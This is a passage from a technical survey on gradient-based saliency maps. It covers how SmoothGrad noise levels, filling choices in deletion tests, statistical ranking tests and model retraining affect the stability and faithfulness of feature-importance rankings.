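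Picard and colleagues explain the problem using a linear model, f(x) = w·x + b, where the raw gradient and SmoothGrad both equal w. Setting feature i to zero lowers the output by w_i x_i, so the best deletion order follows the gradient times the input. If the replacement values instead shift every feature by the same average amount, the effect is proportional to w_i alone. Suppose two features have weights 3 and 1 and values 0.1 and 0.9. Setting them to zero lowers the output by 0.3 and 0.9, so the feature with weight 1 should be deleted first. Lowering each by 0.5 reduces the output by 1.5 and 0.5, so the feature with weight 3 should be deleted first.

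The proposition about noise has a sign error. The added noise is between 0 and 1, so on average it raises the output for features with positive weights, and the order described as optimal gives the worst deletion score. That order would be optimal if the noise were subtracted. The main point still holds, because different ways of filling in removed features favour different methods even in a linear model. The example can't favour SmoothGrad over the raw gradient, since the two are identical in a linear model.

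A more realistic filling isn't always better. Picard and colleagues describe a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If a generative model fills in the erased background with new snow, the classifier still has the evidence it relied on. They instead propose filling with an image optimised so that the network's last hidden layer is close to zero. This removed more information than the standard fillings did for a given amount of strangeness, but the image has to be computed separately for each network.

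Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, found a similar reversal with maps of defects on silicon wafers. They compared four networks, each with an attribution method suited to it, and did not test SmoothGrad. When zeros replaced the removed pixels, a vision transformer explained by its attention weights had the best deletion area, 0.221, and a ResNet18 explained by Grad-CAM had 0.486. When pixels from a blurred copy replaced them, the transformer's area rose to 0.693 and the ResNet18's to 0.559, which was the best of the four. Jia and colleagues suggest that blurring a small cluster of defects leaves enough of it visible for the network to recognise. They prefer zeros for wafers, where zero already means that there is no chip at that position, but photographs have no equivalent value.

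## How much noise should be used, and when is a tie the better report?

Most comparisons so far have used SmoothGrad at a single noise level, usually within the 10–20% range that Smilkov and colleagues chose by eye. Nobody has found a level that suits every model and input.

The amount of noise matters a good deal. In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) changed one setting at a time on 1,735 ImageNet photographs. When they moved σ from 0.2 to 0.1 or 0.3, the average rank correlation between the old and new maps was 2.5 times as high for an adversarially trained GoogLeNet as for an ordinary one. Since a correlation can't exceed 1, the ordinary network's was at most 0.4. With σ fixed at 0.15, they also raised the number of noisy copies from 50 to between 100 and 800. The average structural similarity to the 50-copy maps was only 0.64 for GoogLeNet and 0.79 for ResNet-50, although Smilkov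 and colleagues had seen little change beyond 50 copies. So some of the apparent effect of σ is probably sampling error.

### Choosing σ and n

A reasonable procedure has six steps:

1. Decide what the ranking is for. Ye and Farnia's advice was to favour fidelity when debugging a model and stability when looking for patterns in the world.
2. Pick a varied set of inputs and a list of noise levels, including zero.
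3. At each level, run SmoothGrad twice with different seeds, and raise n until the two top-k sets agree closely, for instance on 95% of their members.
4. Measure the top-k overlap under whatever change the ranking has to survive, such as small shifts of the input or retraining. Run a faithfulness test on the same scores, with more than one filling if it removes features.
5. Plot overlap against faithfulness, drop any level that another level beats on both, and let the purpose decide among the rest.
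6. Check the chosen level on fresh inputs.

Step 3 comes before step 4 because sampling error also lowers the overlap, and by a different amount at each σ. Step 3 can take many copies. In the sine example with σ = 0.2, 50 copies gave the wrong order in about 30% of runs when the gap between the scores was 0.1. Getting that rate below 5% takes about 520 copies.

The sine model, x₁ + 0.2·sin(10x₂), also provides an example of a sweep. The second column below is the chance that two randomly chosen values of x₂ give the features the same order by absolute value. The last two columns give the squared error when the scores are used to predict the effect of random input changes with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.2. Each error is the excess over that of the best possible linear scores, multiplied by 1,000.

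| σ | Same order at two inputs | Extra error, changes of 0.05 | Extra error, changes of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56% | 0.07 | 59.8 |
| 0.05 | 53% | 0 | 44.7 |
| 0.10 | 53% | 0.38 | 17.8 |
| 0.15 | 100% | 1.56 | 2.9 |
| 0.20 | 100% | 2.79 | 0 |

For someone interested in changes of 0.2, σ = 0.2 gives both the most accurate scores and the steadiest order. For changes of 0.05, σ = 0.05 gives the most accurate scores, but the order is no steadier than without noise, and a steadier order means less accurate scores. Low levels of noise don't improve stability here, so testing only one or two of them would wrongly suggest that smoothing doesn't work.

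Sweeping over many inputs is best because faithfulness scores for single images are erratic. Bansal and colleagues found that when only the number of noisy copies changed, the insertion score of a ResNet-50 map had a standard deviation of about 0.04 around a mean of 0.20. Averaging over a dataset largely removes these swings, so a good average doesn't guarantee a good map for any one image.

Sarpong and Commey argue that a ranking should always come with its assumptions. For SmoothGrad, these include σ and whether the gradients were squared. A report should also give n and the seed, so that someone else can reproduce the map. If another seed gives a different top-k set, n was too small.

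### Noise levels that adapt to the input

Some methods set σ automatically. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) object in *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation* that SmoothGrad feeds the model impossible pixel values. With 20% noise on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, 12.6% of the noisy values fell outside the valid range. Their method, AdaptGrad, sets each pixel's σ to its value's distance from the nearer end of the range, divided by about 2.24. On a scale of 0 to 255, a mid-grey pixel at 128 gets σ ≈ 57, one at 250 gets σ ≈ 2, and a pure black or white pixel gets no noise.

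AdaptGrad's maps were more concentrated on a few pixels than SmoothGrad's in all 15 comparisons, across three networks and five underlying methods. On VGG16, the sparseness score was 0.561, against 0.533 for SmoothGrad and 0.542 for the raw gradient. But if pixel values are spread evenly, AdaptGrad's average σ is about 11% of their range, so part of the difference may come from using less noise. AdaptGrad adds no noise to pure black pixels, which make up most of a handwritten digit image. On a test of whether maps change when all the data shift by a constant, AdaptGrad scored 0.348 on digits, the same as the raw gradient, while SmoothGrad scored 0.363. Zhou and colleagues did not remove pixels or compare top-k sets, so it is unclear whether AdaptGrad improves the ranking.

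Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025) show in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* that SmoothGrad-Squared maps can contradict each other at different noise levels. In their explanation, the gradient amplifies rapid variation in the model and the noise removes it, so each σ shows a different frequency band. This explanation works for signed averages, but their formula for squared gradients is wrong. It predicts that the ripple in the sine example almost vanishes from the squared score at σ = 0.2, but the score stays at 2.00 because squared gradients can't cancel.

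Their conclusion is still right, for the simpler reason that wider noise reaches steep regions further away. In the model x₁ + 3·max(0, x₂ − 0.3) at x₂ = 0, the first feature's squared score is always 1. The second's is 9 times the chance that the noise exceeds 0.3, which gives 0.60 at σ = 0.2 and 1.43 at σ = 0.3, so the order reverses.

They propose two remedies. The first picks the σ for each image that maximises σ^(5/2) times the total squared score. It improved on the usual setting on Food-101, but it relies on the faulty formula, and in the sine example the quantity keeps rising with σ, so it has no maximum. The second, SpectralLens, averages the squared maps over many noise levels, drawn evenly between 0 and 1. This avoids choosing a single σ but still requires choosing a range. In the example just given, averaging from 0 to 1 gives the second feature a score of about 2.1 and ranks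 it first, while averaging from 0 to 0.3 gives it 0.4 and ranks it second.

### Which ranks have settled?

Even with a well-chosen σ, some features will score too close together to rank reliably with the number of random draws used. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) presents tests for this problem. The tests estimate the sampling error of each score, and the paper applies them mainly to SHAP and LIME.

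To verify first place, the test compares the top-ranked feature with every other feature. It is stricter than an ordinary one-sided test because that feature was picked for having the highest score, which may have been luck. If the second-ranked feature is the closest competitor, the gap between them must exceed 1.96 standard errors at the 5% level. The procedure then compares second place with everything below it, and continues down the ranking until a comparison fails. Another version ignores the order within the top-k set and tests only whether each member ranks above every non-member.

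Suppose two features score 0.30 and 0.25, and single draws have a standard deviation of 0.5 for both. After 100 draws each, the gap is only 0.7 standard errors. In general, the number of draws each feature needs is about

n = (1.96/gap)² × (sum of the two variances),

which is about 770 here. Halving the gap would quadruple it.

Goldwasser and Hooker applied the tests to neural networks trained on five tabular datasets, with 30 inputs from each and 50 runs per input. The rate of wrong verifications never exceeded the permitted limit. On the German credit data, which has 20 columns, the test at the 5% level verified only the top rank for the median input, no ranks for over a quarter of inputs, and the top six at best. These figures depend on the number of draws, so a failed test means that the ranking needs more draws, not that the features are equally important.

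Their sampling procedures add draws until the test succeeds or the budget runs out. StableSHAP starts with a small sample for every feature, 100 draws in one example. When the test fails for two features, it uses the formula above to estimate how many draws they need, discards their old draws and samples them again. Features whose rank is already clear need no more draws. On a census dataset, marital status was so clearly ahead that its first 100 draws were enough.

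The old draws must be discarded because testing the same growing sample repeatedly would produce too many false verifications. However, each fresh test adds another chance of error. Two independent tests of tied features at the 10% level have a 19% chance of at least one false verification. Limiting the budget limits the number of retests, and in the experiments the error rate sometimes reached the permitted limit (10% and 20%) but never exceeded it. The alternative, SPRT-SHAP, keeps all its draws and uses a stricter test that remains valid however often the sample is checked. It made fewer errors but usually ran out of budget before verifying the order of the top five.

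A version of LIME that picks features one at a time needs a separate test at each step, so Goldwasser and Hooker divide the permitted error by k. This made the method very cautious. Its error was at most 2% on four of the five datasets, and on two datasets it could not determine the top five features at all.

The same idea could apply to SmoothGrad, whose scores are also averages over random draws. SmoothGrad computes every pixel's score from the same noisy copies, so one would have to estimate the error of each difference between scores directly. The approach suits a table with 20 columns better than a photograph, where hundreds of top pixels would each have to score higher than some 150,000 other values.

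### When retrained models disagree

More draws show what ranking a given model would have with unlimited sampling. They can't settle what another model, trained on the same data, would have. Caraker and colleagues prove that if features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated, no ranking can have all three of these properties:

- Faithful: if a model gives feature A a higher score than feature B, A ranks above B.
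- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model.
- Complete: for every pair, one feature ranks above the other.

The proof assumes that one acceptable model scores A above B and another scores B above A. A complete ranking has to put either A or B first, say A. A stable ranking then puts A first for both models. But a faithful ranking must put B first for the second model, so no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify.

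The assumption holds if the two features are interchangeable, meaning that swapping them leaves the data statistically unchanged, and the training method has no built-in preference between them. The argument by Caraker and colleagues needs this interchangeability, although they also state that any positive correlation is enough. But if income determines repayment and the debt ratio is merely correlated with income, a competent model with enough data will rank income first every time.

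The survey found that 68% of datasets were unstable, which suggests that reversals are common in practice. Its power was only 32% at its 10% threshold, so it probably missed many unstable pairs. However, a dataset can count as unstable because of one pair in an otherwise steady ranking.

As a remedy, DASH trains several models with different seeds and averages each feature's absolute SHAP scores. Bootstrap SHAP keeps the same model but resamples the data used to compute the scores. The table shows how often pairs of correlated features changed order in an experiment with ten artificial features in two correlated groups.

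| Method | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.7 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 16.0% | 16.4% | 18.7% |
| Bootstrap SHAP, one model | 16.2% | 16.1% | 18.8% |
| Average over 25 models | 3.8% | 3.1% | 3.7% |
| Ranking only pairs with separate confidence intervals | 0.2% | 0.8% | 3.1% |

Resampling a single model did not reduce the reversals, while averaging 25 models cut them by about four-fifths. The last method did better at lower correlations, but only because it left about 45% of the pairs unranked.

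Averaging alone does not produce ties. If two features were interchangeable, single models would disagree about their order half the time, and so would averages over 25 models, because the features' averages would still differ slightly by chance. The rates in the table therefore suggest that these features differed a little in average importance on the data used, and that averaging revealed the difference. Reporting a tie requires a separate rule. Caraker and colleagues declare a tie when the average gap between two features is less than 1.96 standard errors across the models.

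Reducing the chance of ranking two scores in the wrong order to 5% takes about 2.71 × (spread/gap)² models, where the spread is the standard deviation of the difference between the scores across models. The formula for SHAP draws is the same, except that it uses variation between draws instead of between models. For the least stable pair in a breast cancer dataset, the gap was 0.15 times the spread, so settling the order would take about 120 models, and at some point it is more sensible to report a tie.

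The average over many models can rank two features clearly even when the model in use ranks them the other way. If the mean gap between their scores is half its standard deviation across models, averaging 25 models puts the gap at 2.5 standard errors, which counts as a clear order. Yet about 31% of individual models reverse that order, assuming the differences are roughly normal. Someone debugging a deployed credit model needs that model's own scores, and Caraker and colleagues suggest reporting them next to the average with a warning about instability. Someone asking which factors predict default in general should use the average and its ties. If two features tie at the cut-off, listing both is better than picking one arbitrarily, even if the list then exceeds k.

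### Changing the model instead

Another option is to add noise to the inputs during training, so that the model's raw gradient is already steady. Each noisy input could have come from many originals, so under squared error the network's best prediction is an average of the correct answers for nearby inputs. If the data cover the neighbourhood evenly, this average is the same Gaussian blur as SmoothGrad's. If the sine function were the target, a network trained with noise of σ = 0.2 would learn a ripple with only 14% of its real height. Its raw gradient at x₂ = 0 would be (1, 0.27), the same as the earlier SmoothGrad scores. The map would describe the new model exactly, but that model would predict the ripple badly.

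Adversarial training changes the inputs in ways chosen to mislead the network, rather than at random. Bansal and colleagues added noise to photographs and compared the raw gradients before and after. The average rank correlation was about 36 times as high for adversarially trained networks as for ordinary ones. Since a correlation can't exceed 1, the average for the ordinary networks must have been below 0.03. But adversarial training lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 75.6% to 56.3% for ResNet-50 and from 68.9% to 50.9% for GoogLeNet.

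In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) combine adversarial training with smoothing inside the network. After the first block of layers, they blur each feature map with a Gaussian filter, mix the blurred maps using learned weights and add the result to the originals. They test this on FMNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and ImageNette (a ten-class subset of ImageNet).

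The table gives results for the raw gradient. Output-side instability is the relative change in the map divided by the change in the model's output, so lower is better. Faithfulness is the ROAD score, where higher is better.

| Data | Training | Accuracy | Output-side instability | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMNIST | Ordinary | 89.9% | 11.03 | 0.22 |
| | Adversarial | 79.9% | 13.12 | 0.21 |
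| | Adversarial, smoothed | 80.3% | 11.77 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.9% | 2.33 | 0.20 |
| | Adversarial | 80.5% | 2.55 | 0.23 |
| | Adversarial, smoothed | 80.8% | 2.54 | 0.24 |
| ImageNette | Ordinary | 96.3% | 2.74 | 0.13 |
| | Adversarial | 70.8% | 2.88 | 0.13 |
| | Adversarial, smoothed | 66.6% | 2.77 | 0.19 |

Adversarial training made the maps steadier under noisy inputs, and the smoothing block made them steadier still. Adversarial training also increased output-side instability. Smoothing reduced it, but it stayed above the ordinary network's level on all three datasets. This may be less of a problem than it looks, because adversarial training teaches a network to keep its output steady. That shrinks the measure's divisor, the change in output, so the measure can rise even if the maps change no more than before.

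Smoothing had little effect on faithfulness except on ImageNette, where it rose from 0.13 to 0.19. ROAD tends to score smooth maps higher, so part of that gain may come from the maps' smoothness. Accuracy fell by 10 percentage points on the first two datasets and 30 on ImageNette, but the new models resisted attacks far better. On FMNIST, accuracy under attack rose from 9.5% to 66.8%.

Bhusal and colleagues also showed maps from the three kinds of model to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. The students rated how sufficient the maps were as explanations on a five-point scale, with scores of 2.08 for ordinary training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 with smoothing. When asked to pick the most comprehensible map, 58% chose the smoothed model's, 27% the adversarial model's and 15% the ordinary model's. Their trust in the classification rose in the same order, from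 2.02 to 3.08 and 3.14, although the ordinary models were about 10 points more accurate on the two datasets the students saw. The students could not check what the models relied on, so their ratings measure how convincing the maps looked.
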